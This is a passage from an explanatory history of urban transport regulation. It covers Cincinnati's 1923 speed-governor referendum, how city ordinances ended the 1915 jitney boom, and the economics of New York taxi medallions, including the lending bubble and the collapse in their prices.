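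The whole campaign fund of $1,392.66 came from one manufacturer, Walter Pentlarge, who had hit a four-year-old boy with his car in 1915. The opposition raised $7,365.50 from 2,200 donors and had the support of the Chamber of Commerce, the Academy of Medicine and the Central Labor Council. In full-page advertisements, it warned that the ordinance "builds a wall around the city", because visitors could not drive in without a governor on their cars. The town-line problem was worse with governors than with number plates, because a driver could hang a second plate in a minute but would need a mechanic to fit a governor.

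Opponents also pointed out that a driver could shift into neutral and coast downhill at any speed, a fair objection in a hilly city. A governor set at 25 miles an hour would also have applied the same cap on every street, letting a car through the business district at three times the 1917 limit.

In November 1923 the ordinance lost by 92,427 votes to 14,012, getting only a third as many votes as the petitions had signatures. Money probably contributed to the drop, but signing a petition is easy, and some signers may have changed their minds after considering the cost of fitting their own cars.

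Norton argues that this vote, more than any other event, taught the car industry to fight for its place in the street by making pedestrians responsible for their own safety. The timing only partly supports this, because Charles Hayes of the Chicago Motor Club was already warning of "almost unbearable restrictions" on cars in 1920, and Cincinnati had restricted pedestrians in 1917. The vote seems to have sped up a campaign that had already begun.

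That campaign had to overcome the idea that everyone had a right to use the street, which had helped Banker. In 1921 an Illinois judge struck down a Joliet rule that made pedestrians use crosswalks or cross at right angles, according to Norton's *When Cities Treated Cars as Dangerous Intruders*. But Los Angeles passed a lasting pedestrian ordinance in 1925, and a national conference made it the basis of a model for other cities in 1927–28, according to ITS International's *Walk don't walk actually just don't walk*. Cities could copy one another's rules without a state forcing them to, and in this case the uniform rule favoured drivers.

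Speed governors still had some support in 1926, when 318 police chiefs surveyed by the magazine *American City* favoured requiring them and 161 were opposed. The chiefs suggested maximum speeds of 20 to 55 miles an hour. Traffic deaths in Cincinnati rose from 103 in 1923 to 157 in 1929 and 201 in 1934, though nobody can say how many governors would have prevented.

Courts might have struck down the ordinance even if voters had approved it. Congressman Alfred Allen predicted during the campaign that judges would find it unreasonable. A few years later, an Ohio trial court refused to admit Akron's speed ordinance as evidence because it conflicted with state law, according to the Ohio Supreme Court's *Schneiderman v. Sesanstein* (1929). A century after the Cincinnati vote, Ohio's cities were still asking the legislature for more control over speed limits. By 2023, Cincinnati officials were trying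 a new reading of state law that would let them lower some limits more easily, according to WYSU's *One Ohio city has found a way to lower speed limits* (2023).

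## How did city ordinances end the jitney boom of 1915?

In 1915 cities across North America used their licensing power over vehicles for hire to restrict jitneys, which carried several passengers at a time along a roughly fixed route.

In July 1914 a Los Angeles car salesman named Draper noticed people waiting for the streetcar on First Street. He put a sign in his car offering to take them three miles to Boyle Heights for a "jitney", slang for five cents. About 30 drivers were doing the same by October, and nearly a thousand by mid-November, according to The Saturday Evening Post's *Will Uber Share the Jitney's Fate?* (2015), which draws on a 1915 article by Will Payne. Many people in the city were out of work and could buy a used Model T Ford on easy terms.

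A few drivers had offered similar rides before, but most investors assumed that nobody could make money carrying passengers by car for a nickel, the streetcar fare. The idea took off after people heard that Los Angeles drivers were clearing $12 to $15 a day at that fare, as Davis found in *Competition's Moment* (1989), a history of the Canadian jitney. Jitneys reached Vancouver in November 1914 and Toronto by the following April, and within a year they were running in 175 American cities. The reports of profits were far too optimistic, and Payne doubted that a driver made more than $3 a day.

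Nobody knows how many jitneys there were. The usual figure for the United States is 62,000 in mid-1915, which Davis repeats from trade magazines and other histories without explaining how anyone counted them. Saltzman and Solomon, in *Jitney Operations in the United States*, give about 24,000 for 1916. The magazine *The Motor Bus* produced that estimate by counting its subscribers and assuming that an equal number of drivers did not subscribe. Drivers were already quitting by 1916, which may explain some of the difference, but neither figure is reliable. Davis's Canadian total of 3,500 to 3,800 is better supported, because he added up the highest number reported in each city.

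### Half the passengers on some streets

In Paterson, Bridgeport and Detroit, some jitneys took as much as half of the streetcars' rush-hour passengers, and a larger share at other times of day. Saltzman and Solomon's figures cover only the streets where jitneys ran, so the streetcar companies probably lost a smaller share across their whole networks.

The companies' own estimates need more caution. A Los Angeles streetcar company put its losses at $3 million a year, according to Reason's *Taxis and Jitneys*. But PBS SoCal's *Free the Jitney!* gives 150,000 jitney riders a day in 1915. At a nickel each, they would have paid about $2.7 million a year, so the company could not have lost $3 million even if all of them had come from the streetcars. Payne counted only about 60,000 riders a day. He estimated that jitneys took in just over $1 million a year, about three-quarters of which would otherwise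 have gone to the streetcars.

The other quarter presumably came from people who would otherwise have walked or stayed home. Jitneys also took in far more nationally than the streetcars lost, according to the Independent Institute's summary of research by economists Ross Eckert and George Hilton.

Still, the losses hurt streetcar companies. Winnipeg's blamed jitneys for more than $1 million in lost fares between 1915 and April 1918, and it ran its first deficit in June 1917, according to Taxi Library's *Winnipeg Cab History*.

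### Five kinds of rule

The surety bond, which guaranteed compensation to people injured by a jitney, did the most damage to the trade. In 1919 an American streetcar expert said that no restriction amounted to anything "except a rigid bond". Des Moines required a bond of $2,000, Austin $5,000 and San Francisco $10,000. Drivers had to pay a company a yearly premium to back the bond, and many companies refused to sell one. Davis reports that Canadian insurers would not cover jitneys at any price in mid-1915. Drivers turned to small American firms, which often failed, periodically forcing hundreds of drivers across North America out of business.

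Licence fees varied widely. Des Moines charged $15 a year for a five-seat car. Austin charged jitneys $50 and other cars for hire $3. Fees from Austin's sixty or so jitneys would have raised $3,000 a year, most of which would have covered the $2,500 or so the city expected to spend on extra policing. The Austin figures come from *Ex parte Bogle* (1915), a Texas Court of Criminal Appeals case in which a driver challenged the ordinance. Edmonton set its fee so high that the Alberta Supreme Court blocked it.

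Many cities fixed routes and hours. A Des Moines driver had to file a timetable and the two end points of the route, and stick to them. Some cities required drivers to stay on duty for 12 to 16 hours a day, which ruled out anyone who only wanted to pick up a few passengers on the way to work. Full-time drivers often supported rules against part-timers. Davis argues that route rules helped the drivers who remained, because passengers learned where to wait for them.

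When cities banned jitneys from streets with streetcars, the jitneys lost their best customers. In August 1916 San Francisco barred them from Market Street and capped the number of drivers at 700, according to *Jitneys or sharing economy of 1915* (2016). About 2,000 jitneys had been running there during the 1915 world's fair. Iowa's legislature, by contrast, forbade its cities to keep jitneys off streets with streetcars.

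Finally, some governments required new operators to get a certificate of "public convenience and necessity", the same test of need that many cities used to refuse new cabs. California began requiring one in 1917 for cars running as carriers, but exempted operators already in business. Edmonton and Toronto later gave the local street railway a veto over jitney routes or licences. The number of licensed jitneys in Toronto fell from 268 in 1923 to one in 1927.

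Five other Canadian cities gave their streetcar companies exclusive rights to carry passengers. In Hamilton, dozens of drivers defied the ban for four months in 1928, while police issued $20 fines totaling $45,000. The city later refunded the money.

### What a bond cost a driver

An Austin driver with a five-seat Ford would owe $50 a year for a licence. The insurers approached on behalf of Austin's drivers would not write the required bond, so there is no local price for it, but Davis gives a typical premium of $200 to $250 a year. Davis also estimates that a jitney driver earned at most $2.00 to $2.50 a day after expenses. At the midpoints of these ranges, the driver would pay $225 a year for the bond and earn $2.25 a day.

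The driver would then have to work 22 days to pay for the licence and another 100 for the bond. Someone working six days a week would clear $702 a year before these charges and $427 after them, or about $1.37 a day. Someone working two days a week would clear $234, which is less than the $275 due. Even at $120, the cheapest premium Davis mentions, the bond and licence together would take about 76 days' earnings. The driver of an ordinary hire car in Austin could pay the $3 fee with less than two days' work and needed no bond.

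A bond requirement could leave some drivers in business, depending on whether anyone would sell them a bond and at what price. When police arrested the driver in the Austin case, nearly two months after the ordinance passed, nobody had applied for a jitney licence there. But drivers posted 91 bonds in San Antonio, where the required sum was $10,000, and 89 in Fort Worth, where it was $2,500. The court upheld Austin's ordinance, partly because it thought a suitable driver could comply. In a later Iowa case, *Star Transportation Co. v. City of Mason City*, the bond would have cost about $600 a year for each bus, while no other bus or taxi in the city paid more than $20 for a licence.

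### The streetcar companies' case

The streetcar companies argued that jitneys competed with them without the same obligations. To run tracks through the streets, a company needed a franchise, a contract with the city that imposed expensive duties. Austin's company had to pave its tracks and a foot of street on either side, which had cost it over $300,000 and was costing about $30,000 a year. It also paid taxes of $58.76 a year for each passenger space, while the licence for a jitney with four passenger seats cost $12.50 a seat. Jitneys drove mostly on the paved streets.

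Atlanta's company also paved streets and had to give the city 2 percent of its gross income, according to Chambliss (2008) in *A Question of Progress and Welfare*. In Baltimore, streetcar revenue helped pay for the parks. If jitneys took the passengers, these cities would have to find the money elsewhere.

This was a good argument for changing how cities paid for streets and parks, but a weaker one for getting rid of jitneys. The companies had accepted many of these duties when they had little competition. A city that let in competitors could have reduced the duties, though it would then have had to raise other taxes.

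The companies also relied on cross-subsidy, using profits from one group of passengers to cover losses on another. Suppose a short ride costs the company three cents and a long ride to a thinly settled suburb costs eight. If everyone pays a nickel, the company gains two cents on each short ride and loses three on each long one, so it needs three short rides for every two long ones to break even. If jitneys take one of those three, the company has to raise fares, cut service to the suburb or lose money. Many suburban homeowners, whose home values depended partly on the streetcar, believed the companies' warnings about this.

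On safety, the companies could cite drivers who could not pay the people they injured. Both sides in the Austin case agreed that few jitney drivers had any financial resources, though some owned their Fords, and that jitneys had more accidents per passenger than any other common form of passenger transport. Because the driver challenging the ordinance accepted this, it is better evidence than a company's complaint, but the court gave no figures.

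Streetcar companies did not need a bond for the same purpose, because they had property that an injured person could claim against. The Iowa Supreme Court noted in *Huston v. City of Des Moines* (1916) that such claims even came ahead of the company's mortgages. This justified treating jitneys differently from streetcars, but did less to justify exempting other cars, whose drivers might also be unable to pay.

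### Protection, and for whom

Eckert and Hilton (1972), in *The Jitneys*, argued that cities suppressed jitneys to protect the streetcars, and that requiring a bond was the most effective way to do this. They argued that the suppression caused many of the later problems of urban transport. According to the Mackinac Center, they also quoted the streetcar industry's main trade journal, which called the jitney "a malignant growth".

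Some of the best evidence for their view comes from Atlanta. In 1915 Preston Arkwright, president of the streetcar company, helped draft an ordinance that would have required jitneys to post a $10,000 bond and pay a $100 licence fee, both higher than for any other motor vehicle in the city. He lobbied the council to pass it and offered his company's lawyers to defend it. In Canada, the general manager of Hamilton's streetcar system said openly that jitneys could not survive "even a small proportion" of the regulation that applied to street railways.

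But the streetcar companies did not always get their way. Atlanta's jitneys kept running for four years while their drivers fought the city in court, and the council then adopted milder rules. The council banned jitneys from most of the city only in 1925, after a report by a consultant the streetcar company had paid.

Davis agrees that cities were protecting the streetcars, but thinks they were also protecting their own tax revenue. Politicians could usually win more votes by attacking a streetcar company than by helping it. They turned against jitneys largely because the city taxed the company's income and could not collect nearly as much from hundreds of drivers who barely made a living. Streetcar workers wanted to keep their jobs, and downtown merchants blamed jitneys for traffic. Regulatory capture alone does not easily explain ordinances that benefited so many groups.

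Some of the rules that threatened jitney drivers would also have protected passengers from racial discrimination. Atlanta's streetcar company asked the state to class jitneys as common carriers, which the drivers feared would force them to accept Black passengers. The company was exploiting white fears of mixed seating, and the drivers responded by promising to refuse Black riders. Jitney owners in Los Angeles opposed a rule against turning people away because of their race.

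### Were rush-hour passengers worth having?

Streetcar companies said jitneys skimmed the "cream" of the trade, meaning short-distance passengers at rush hour. Davis disputes that these passengers were profitable, since a company had to keep extra cars and crews for rush hour and had little use for them the rest of the day. In December 1913, Vancouver's streetcar system needed 70 percent more cars at rush hour than for its basic service. In Toronto, 42 percent of passengers had to stand during the evening rush in March 1914, even though the company was running more than twice as many cars as at noon.

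If jitneys carried some of the rush-hour crowd, a streetcar company could own fewer cars and give its remaining passengers a better ride. In 1918 the general manager of New Jersey's main streetcar company testified that jitneys had been a "godsend" at rush hour, because his company could not handle the traffic.

Davis is probably right about the cost of the rush hour, but jitneys also ran at other times. In the three cities with the heaviest losses, they took an even larger share of passengers during the quieter hours, when streetcars had empty seats and an extra passenger cost almost nothing to carry. So even if the companies were wrong about which passengers were the most profitable, they could still have lost those passengers to jitneys.

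The rules on hours look badly designed, even from the streetcar companies' point of view. Drivers who worked only at rush hour eased crowding on the streetcars when they were fullest. Cities that required 12 or more hours on duty excluded those drivers and kept the ones who also took midday passengers.

### Drivers who would have quit anyway

About 90 percent of American jitneys disappeared within three years, according to The Saturday Evening Post, and the ordinances were only part of the reason. Many drivers had overestimated their profits by ignoring depreciation, the loss in a car's value as it wears out. A driver who paid $300 for a used Ford and wore it out in a year would lose almost a dollar each working day, but might not notice until the car stopped working and there was no money to replace it.

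Saltzman and Solomon also blame inexperienced drivers and shortages of parts and fuel around the First World War. Better jobs probably drew other drivers away. Jitneys had multiplied when unemployment was high, and they came back in large numbers during the 1930s, when it was high again.

Winnipeg had 663 cars operating as taxis in 1915, including jitneys. The number fell to 450 in 1917 and 172 in 1918, when the city banned jitneys. More than two-fifths of the decline came before the ban, though earlier regulations may have caused some of that.

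In Ottawa and Montreal, jitneys disappeared without a ban. Ottawa's first two cars took in $2.70 on their first day and stopped running after four. Montreal never had many more than 15. Davis argues that jitneys needed to "swarm", because passengers would not wait for one unless they came often. He found that where hundreds of drivers joined the trade, cities had to force them out. Hamilton's last holdouts included 21 people who had been driving jitneys for at least seven years, so the work could support some drivers long after the boom.

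Jitneys also survived in a few American cities where the law was weak or officials did not enforce it. Jersey City's mayor, Frank Hague, was powerful enough to stop the streetcar company from getting restrictions passed or enforced. The jitneys there gradually turned into dozens of small bus companies, and Saltzman and Solomon saw little sign in 1973 that these companies' service was worse than New York's. In Atlantic City, individual owners ran jitneys through a cooperative that was still operating in 1973. But jitneys helped put the streetcar companies in Atlantic City and Bridgeport out of business, which suggests that the industry's fears were not just a pretext, although both companies were already in financial trouble.

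### A safety rule or an exclusion rule?

The Iowa judges refused to ask whether Des Moines had passed its ordinance to help the streetcars, saying that voters, not courts, should deal with a council's motives. That leaves the rule's content to judge. A safety rule should address a danger that the vehicle creates, apply to other vehicles that create the same danger, and be one that a competent driver can meet at a reasonable cost. The rules that Portland, Oregon, was considering in March 1915 mostly met these standards. They included an examination for every driver, brake inspections at least once a month and a $3 licence, according to the Morning Oregonian's *Jitney Inspection Is Decided Upon* (1915).

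Bonds are harder to classify, because they compensated injured people and also drove out competitors. In *Jitney Bus Ass'n of Wilkes-Barre v. City of Wilkes-Barre* (1917), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania accepted a $2,500 bond but struck out the requirement that it come from a surety company. Several surety companies had refused to cover jitneys. The judges thought a driver should be able to deposit cash instead, or find property owners to guarantee the sum. That would have protected the public just as well and let more drivers comply.

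The California Supreme Court had allowed the same kind of restriction two years earlier, in *In Re Cardinal* (1915). It reasoned that the state supervised surety companies, while a private guarantor might have no money when someone made a claim. This is a fair objection to private guarantors, but it does not apply to cash. Drivers could also share the risk. In the 1920s, jitney operators in St. Louis formed an association that provided insurance and set their routes, and their cars kept running until the public transit system bought them out in 1965.

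Atlanta's 1925 ordinance clearly protected the streetcar company from competition. It banned jitneys from streets with streetcar lines and from parallel streets within two blocks, however safe the car or driver. It applied only to vehicles with 20 seats or fewer, at a time when the streetcar company was starting to use buses. Requiring a certificate of public convenience and necessity can also keep out a safe driver.

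An exclusion rule might still be worth having if it keeps a suburban line open, but the city should give that as its reason and show that the line depends on the rule. The same applies to a rule meant to protect jobs, as supporters of Minneapolis's human-monitor requirement hoped theirs would. Atlanta's council was fairly open about its reasons. Alderman J. L. McLendon, who chaired the committee responsible, said that abolishing jitneys would relieve traffic and let the power company earn a fair return. He said that if either the jitney or the streetcar had to go, "common sense" showed it should be the jitney.

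## How does a limit on taxis turn a permit into a million-dollar asset?

New York limited its cabs later than most big American cities. In 1934, 50 of 93 cities surveyed already required a new cab operator to prove that the public needed its service, but New York did not. The number of cabs there peaked at 21,000 in 1931, according to Schaller and Gilbert's *Villain or Bogeyman*, and the Depression led more unemployed people to look for work as drivers.

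The Haas Act, an ordinance that took effect on 9 March 1937, stopped the police department's hack bureau from licensing more cabs. The city's aldermen blamed the glut of cabs for traffic jams, accidents, long hours and low pay. They also complained that some owners had transferred their cabs to others to avoid paying accident victims.

A man named Rudack applied for a licence six weeks too late and sued when the city refused him. In *Rudack v. Valentine*, Rosenman (1937) ruled for the city. The judge conceded that the law would discriminate between people who had licences and people who wanted them, but thought the state of the industry justified the discrimination.

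Accounts of how many licences the Act froze range from about 12,000 to 16,900, but the best figure is about 13,550. The provisions Rosenman quoted set no number but renewed the licence of every cab then in operation, and Rosenman counted 13,555 of these. City Limits gives 13,595 and the D.C. Office of the Chief Financial Officer gives 13,566, small differences that could come from counting on slightly different dates. The 16,900 in the Mercatus Center's *Taxicab Cartels Restrict Entry into Market at the Expense of Consumers* is too high to fit any of these counts.

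### Why a licence was worth so little in 1937

A licence cost $10, and City Limits quotes the historian Graham Hodges as saying that nobody expected it to be worth more. That expectation was reasonable, because the city had frozen the number of cabs at a level higher than the trade could support. Over the next few years owners gave up nearly 1,800 licences, and the total settled at 11,787. The Act let owners sell their licences, so anyone leaving the trade who could find a buyer would presumably have sold. Since so many owners let their licences lapse instead, it seems that a licence was worth almost nothing.

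After the Second World War, the city's economy grew but the number of cabs did not. The hack bureau could have issued more licences if a public hearing showed a need for them, but it never did, and the city removed this power in 1971. Owners had the right to renew their licences every year, so a buyer got a licence that might last indefinitely. These transferable permits are called medallions, after the metal plate on the hood of each cab.

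A medallion cost about $5,000 in 1950. The price reached $100,000 in 1985 and $200,000 in 1997, according to Rosenthal (2019), a New York Times investigation.

### Working out the price

Bagchi, in *A Tale of Two Cities*, a study of medallion prices in New York and Chicago, starts from the idea that a medallion should cost as much as its expected future profits are worth today. A simple version needs four numbers:

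- R is the economic rent the medallion earns in a year, after paying for the car, the fuel and the driver's time.
- r is the interest rate, or what the buyer could earn by investing the money elsewhere.
- g is the rate at which the rent grows each year.
- λ is the chance each year that the protection ends and the medallion becomes worthless.

Suppose someone buys a medallion at price P and holds it for a year. They collect R. There is then a probability of 1 − λ that they still own something valuable, which is now worth (1 + g)P. Buying the medallion is exactly as good as investing the money elsewhere if

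P(1 + r) = R + (1 − λ)(1 + g)P

Solving for P gives R/(r − g + λ + λg). The last term is tiny, so the price is roughly

P ≈ R/(r − g + λ)

This only works if r + λ is larger than g. Otherwise the rent grows so fast that no finite price is high enough.

The figures below are illustrative. The rent is $30,000 a year in every row.

| Interest rate (r) | Growth (g) | Yearly chance protection ends (λ) | Price |
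|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 0 | $750,000 |
| 5% | 1% | 10% | about $214,000 |
| 5% | 2% | 0 | $1,000,000 |
| 9% | 1% | 0 | $375,000 |

A buyer who becomes slightly more optimistic about growth will pay another $250,000 for the same cab, while one who starts to worry about the cap will pay less than a third as much. Medallion prices therefore depend heavily on what people believe about city politics.

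A rent of $30,000 is close to what some owners collected. In the early 1990s, many owners leased out just the medallion, and the drivers supplied their own cars. Schaller and Gilbert put the income from such a lease at $620 a week in 1993, or about $32,000 a year. The owner paid insurance, taxes and fees out of this, so the actual rent was lower.

Medallions of this kind sold for about $220,000 a few years later, so the lease brought in almost 15 percent of the price each year before those costs. That is a high return for a permit that renews automatically. It may have been this high because buyers saw a real risk that the city would raise the cap, as two mayors, Ed Koch and David Dinkins, had recently tried to do.

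### The transitional gains trap

In 1975 the economist Gordon Tullock described why a privilege like this is hard to abolish even when it no longer makes anyone unusually rich, a problem he called the "transitional gains trap".

An owner who got the illustrative $750,000 medallion for $10 and sells it gains almost the full price. The new owner collects $30,000 in the first year, which is 4 percent of the price, and the medallion's value grows by 1 percent. The total return is 5 percent, the same as the buyer could have earned elsewhere. The seller, who may have retired on the money, has therefore taken the whole gain from the cap.

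If the city then removes the cap, the new owner loses $750,000 without having received a windfall. That owner has a strong reason to fight for the cap, and deserves more sympathy than the person who paid $10. The city could compensate owners, but buying out the current 13,587 medallions at $750,000 each would cost about $10 billion.

Wyman (2013) argues in *Problematic Private Property* that New York's medallions are an inefficient form of property that survived because of pressure from powerful interest groups. The trap helps explain why that pressure could last for generations. It does not settle whether the cap was a good idea, which depends on how it affected passengers and traffic.

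New York does not fit Tullock's theory perfectly. Someone who bought a medallion for $100,000 in 1985 and sold it for $1 million in 2014 earned about 8 percent a year from the price increase, plus rent. Many later buyers therefore got windfalls too, presumably because earlier prices did not reflect so much future growth.

The first holders of taxi medallions made the biggest gains. The Mercatus Center calculates that medallions returned 15.5 percent a year over 80 years, but that figure depends heavily on the starting price of $10. A medallion worth $5,000 in 1950 and $1 million in 2014 returned less than 9 percent a year.

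### Drivers who lease

Most of the rent goes to the medallion's owner, who may not be the person driving. The city limited the number of cabs but not the number of drivers, so drivers had to compete for cabs.

Until 1979 fleet drivers typically received a share of the fares. The city's Taxi and Limousine Commission then legalised leasing, under which a driver pays a flat fee for each shift or week and keeps whatever is left. In 1993 an average fleet driver took in $182.81 in a shift, paid $82.69 for the lease and $16.20 for fuel, and went home with $83.92 after about 11 hours. (The lease fee also covered the car, so only part of it was economic rent.)

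Leasing moved money from drivers to owners. Between 1981 and 1986, fleet owners went from having $33 left per shift for their remaining costs and profit to having $57. Drivers' total compensation fell by 11 percent, partly because they lost most of their fringe benefits.

Critics of the medallion system, such as Edward Rogoff, argued that fare increases only drive up medallion prices. Schaller and Gilbert disagree. After fares went up in 1987, the average fleet driver took in $28.96 more per shift. Lease fees rose by $12.50, so the driver kept more than half of the increase. A union contract covering about 1,800 cabs limited owners to half of any extra revenue, and other owners had to compete for the same drivers.

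But the gain did not last. After inflation, fleet drivers earned 5 percent less in 1993 than in 1986, despite another fare increase in 1990. Drivers for neighbourhood car services, which faced no cap, took home between $40 and $100 a shift, mostly towards the lower end. This suggests that competition for driving work held down pay in both trades.

Schaller and Gilbert conclude that leasing harmed drivers more than the cap did. But the two are hard to separate, since an owner can charge a driver to use a medallion only because the driver can't get one from the city for $10.

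Harvir Singh and his father started leasing in 2017 for about $1,000 a week, according to *The Real Economics of an NYC Taxi Medallion in 2025* (AutoMarketplace, 2025). In 2019 they bought a medallion for about $220,000, with monthly loan payments of about $1,100. The lease had cost nearly four times as much per month as the loan, although an owner has other costs that a lease may cover.

### The city sells medallions

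The city issued no new medallions for almost 60 years. When it auctioned some in the 1990s, they sold for $175,000 to $200,000 each. Michael Bloomberg, who faced a $3.8 billion budget gap when he became mayor in 2002, then began selling 1,000 more. He said the growing city needed more cabs, but he also wanted the revenue.

The city held 16 medallion auctions between 2004 and 2014. It asked for sealed bids above minimums that kept rising, a method officials thought would bring in the most money. One city advertisement said a medallion was "better than the stock market". According to Rosenthal, the city's website overstated average prices by 13 percent for a time.

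One pair of medallions for wheelchair-accessible cabs sold for $2.5 million at the first auction since 2008, according to ABC11's *2 New York City taxi medallions fetch $2.5 million at auction*. Under Bloomberg and his successor, Bill de Blasio, the city made more than $855 million from medallion sales and taxes on private sales. It had hoped for much more, and in 2013 officials expected about $1 billion from another 2,000 medallions, according to Brooklyn Eagle's *New York state's highest court upholds livery street-hail service* (2013).

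The auctions gave the city a conflict of interest, because the Taxi and Limousine Commission was supposed to regulate the trade but now also raised more money when medallion prices were high. In 2011 Andrew Murstein, president of a company that lent to medallion buyers, described the city as more or less a partner. The auctions also made Tullock's trap harder to escape, because some of the people who would lose from open entry had bought their medallions directly from the city at full price.

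### How drivers borrowed a million dollars

Between 2002 and 2014 the price of a medallion rose from $200,000 to more than $1 million, while drivers' incomes barely changed. About 4,000 drivers bought medallions in those years. Rosenthal, who interviewed 450 people and reviewed thousands of loans and other documents, found that much of the price increase came from easier credit.

Lenders once required a large down payment and repayment within five to ten years. By 2013 many buyers were putting down nothing. Some loans lasted up to 50 years, and others were interest-only, so the driver's payments never reduced the debt. Under most of the contracts Rosenthal reviewed, the interest rate rose to as much as 24 percent if the driver had not repaid the loan in three years. This forced drivers to keep refinancing, with new fees each time.

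Easier loan terms let buyers bid more for a medallion without earning more. Schaller and Gilbert had already found a mild case of this in 1987. A monthly payment of $1,490 would support a seven-year loan on a $100,000 medallion or a ten-year loan on a $125,000 one. At an illustrative interest rate of 5 percent, the same payment would support an interest-only loan of about $358,000.

Some owners also pushed prices up on purpose. Evgeny Freidman, who had a large fleet, said he overpaid at city auctions to raise the value of the medallions he already owned.

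Mohammed Hoque, an immigrant from Bangladesh who made about $30,000 in 2014, bought a medallion that year for $1 million. With fees and interest, he agreed to repay $1.7 million. His loan payments took $5,000 of the $6,400 a month he could earn as an owner. Typical buyers at the peak earned about $5,000 a month and paid about $4,500 of it to lenders. Many could keep up with their payments only by borrowing more as their medallions rose in value.

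Officials were warned at least twice. Gary Roth, an analyst at the taxi commission, raised concerns about the loans in a 2010 report. In 2014, state bank examiners gave their superiors a presentation showing that medallion prices had risen 455 percent since 2001. Meanwhile, the federal agency that regulates credit unions had exempted medallion loans from a rule requiring a 20 percent down payment.

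Lenders told Rosenthal that regulators had approved their practices, and that some drivers had been happy to take out cash as prices rose. Drivers who sold near the peak made money. But employees of the lenders said that drivers almost never had a lawyer when they signed, and that they relied on brokers whom the banks often paid.

### The collapse

Medallion prices began to fall sharply in late 2014. Lenders that had depended on refinancing called in their loans, and debt collectors seized medallions from drivers who missed payments. By 2019 more than 950 owners had filed for bankruptcy, including 40 percent of the people who bought at the city's February 2014 auction. Several credit unions failed, which cost the national fund that insures them more than $750 million. In 2018 eight drivers died by suicide, three of them medallion owners with overwhelming loans.

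At first New York City refused to fund a bailout. The City Council set up a task force on how to help over-indebted owners, which led to the council's *Report of the Taxi Medallion Task Force*. Attempts to get relief through the courts failed, according to *Distressed Drivers*, a Columbia law note that argues for government help.

In late 2021, after drivers went on hunger strike, the city agreed to a larger programme. Participating lenders would cut a driver's debt to $200,000. The city would pay $30,000 of this and guarantee the remaining $170,000 against default. For someone who owed $915,000, as Hoque did in 2019, the lender would have written off $715,000.

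This programme could help borrowers only if their lenders agreed. Singh and his father had paid consistently but got no relief, because their lender and the city could not agree on how much debt to forgive. They had to refinance in 2024 at 9 percent, up from 5 percent, with the balance due again in two years.

The average medallion price reached a low of $79,106 in May 2021 and recovered to $137,330 a year later, according to *Rising Medallions Could Be Good News for All NYC Transportation* by Matthew Daus, who chaired the taxi commission during the first Bloomberg auctions. In February 2025 the commissioner gave a range of $90,000 to $200,000, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Current medallion values and TLC's role in the market* (2025).

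By October 2026, medallions were selling for around $100,000, about 90 percent below their peak (Nessen and Khalifeh, 2026, *NYC's taxi union teams with Uber, hedge fund to demand healthcare*). The investment firm MarbleGate owns more than 2,000 of them.

Cheap medallions have not made drivers financially comfortable. The taxi commission found that the average yellow cab driver takes home between $40,000 and $58,000 a year before taxes, and that operating costs have risen about 16 percent since 2022, according to *Fare hikes on yellow taxi cabs could keep drivers out of poverty* (Khalifeh, 2026). *Driving to death* (Khalifeh, 2026) describes a driver who died at work that summer. He had been paying a medallion company at least $800 a week under a contract that would have given him the car after three years.

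### Ride-hailing or a credit bubble?

City officials and lenders mostly blamed the collapse in medallion prices on ride-hailing companies, which began operating without medallions in 2011. Rosenthal mostly blamed the loans. Almost all of the industry veterans he interviewed, including many lenders, said prices would have collapsed even without Uber.

Bagchi tested several possible causes using 1,078 medallion sales in New York between 2009 and 2016. Uber and Lyft did not publish ridership for most of this period, so Bagchi used Google searches for their names as a substitute, and compared monthly medallion prices with these searches, taxi revenue, the interest rate on medallion loans and drivers' wages. Prices were higher when taxis took in more money, and lower when interest rates were higher or more people searched for Uber.

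Searches for "Uber" in New York rose from an average of 9 in 2013 to 86 in 2016, on a scale where 100 is the peak. Bagchi estimates that this rise was associated with a drop of about $275,000 in the price of an independent medallion, whose owner must also drive. The average price of these medallions fell by about $343,000 over the same years, so the rise of Uber would account for about four-fifths of the fall. For medallions owned by fleets, it would account for about three-quarters.

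These estimates probably overstate Uber's effect. Searches for Uber were rising in the same years that lenders were leaving the market, and the study didn't measure how large a down payment lenders required or whether they would lend at all. Some of the effect of tighter credit could therefore have been attributed to Uber. Bagchi also says it would be hard, if not impossible, to isolate any single cause.

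Chicago is little help in separating the effect of Uber from the effect of lending, because it had both problems at about the same time as New York. Average medallion prices in Chicago fell from about $351,000 in 2013 to $62,000 in 2016, and Bagchi found that the growth of Uber could explain the entire drop. But Rosenthal later showed that New York investors had bought almost half of Chicago's medallions and brought their lending methods with them.

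Rosenthal's main argument against the ride-hailing explanation is that revenue per yellow cab fell only about 10 percent after Uber arrived, while medallion prices fell 90 percent. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a medallion's price depends on the rent left after costs, not on revenue. Suppose a cab takes in $150,000 a year and costs $120,000 to run, including the driver's pay. If revenue falls 10 percent and costs stay the same, the rent falls by half, from $30,000 to $15,000. If buyers also start to expect a 10 percent chance each year that the medallion will become worthless, its price drops from $750,000 to about $107,000. Ride-hailing could therefore have caused a fall of this size without a bubble.

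The peak is harder to explain without easy credit. Part of the rise was a normal response to lower interest rates. Rates on medallion loans ranged from 5.90 percent down to 3.51 percent between 2009 and 2016. With a rent of $30,000 growing at 1 percent, a fall from the top of that range to the bottom would raise the price from about $612,000 to $1.2 million. But this calculation assumes that buyers saw no risk to the cap. A yearly risk of 3 percent would have kept the price below $550,000 even at the lowest interest rate.

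Some buyers' confidence was understandable, since the cap had lasted more than 70 years. Bagchi points out that medallion owners were not alone in failing to foresee how fast Uber would grow. In 2014 a well-known commentator valued the company at $5.9 billion, when investors had just valued it at $17 billion. Two years later it raised money at a valuation of $66 billion. But lenders had less excuse for giving million-dollar loans to people whose payments would consume nearly all their income. Those loans were dangerous even if the cap was safe, because they depended on prices continuing to rise.

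If easy credit had been the only problem, the price should have fallen back to near its 2002 level of $200,000. It is now about half that, even before adjusting for inflation. Competition from ride-hailing is the most likely reason, although expensive loans and a shortage of lenders are probably also keeping the price down.

The cap no longer seems to limit the number of yellow cabs. *Uber Opens NYC Driver Waitlist as FHV Trips Rise* (AutoMarketplace, 2025) reports that owners had 2,971 medallions in storage in December 2025, more than a fifth of the total. In 1937 owners let licences lapse when they couldn't use them, but today's owners are keeping theirs, perhaps because they expect the rent to come back.

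## Did taxi limits serve the public or the permit holders?

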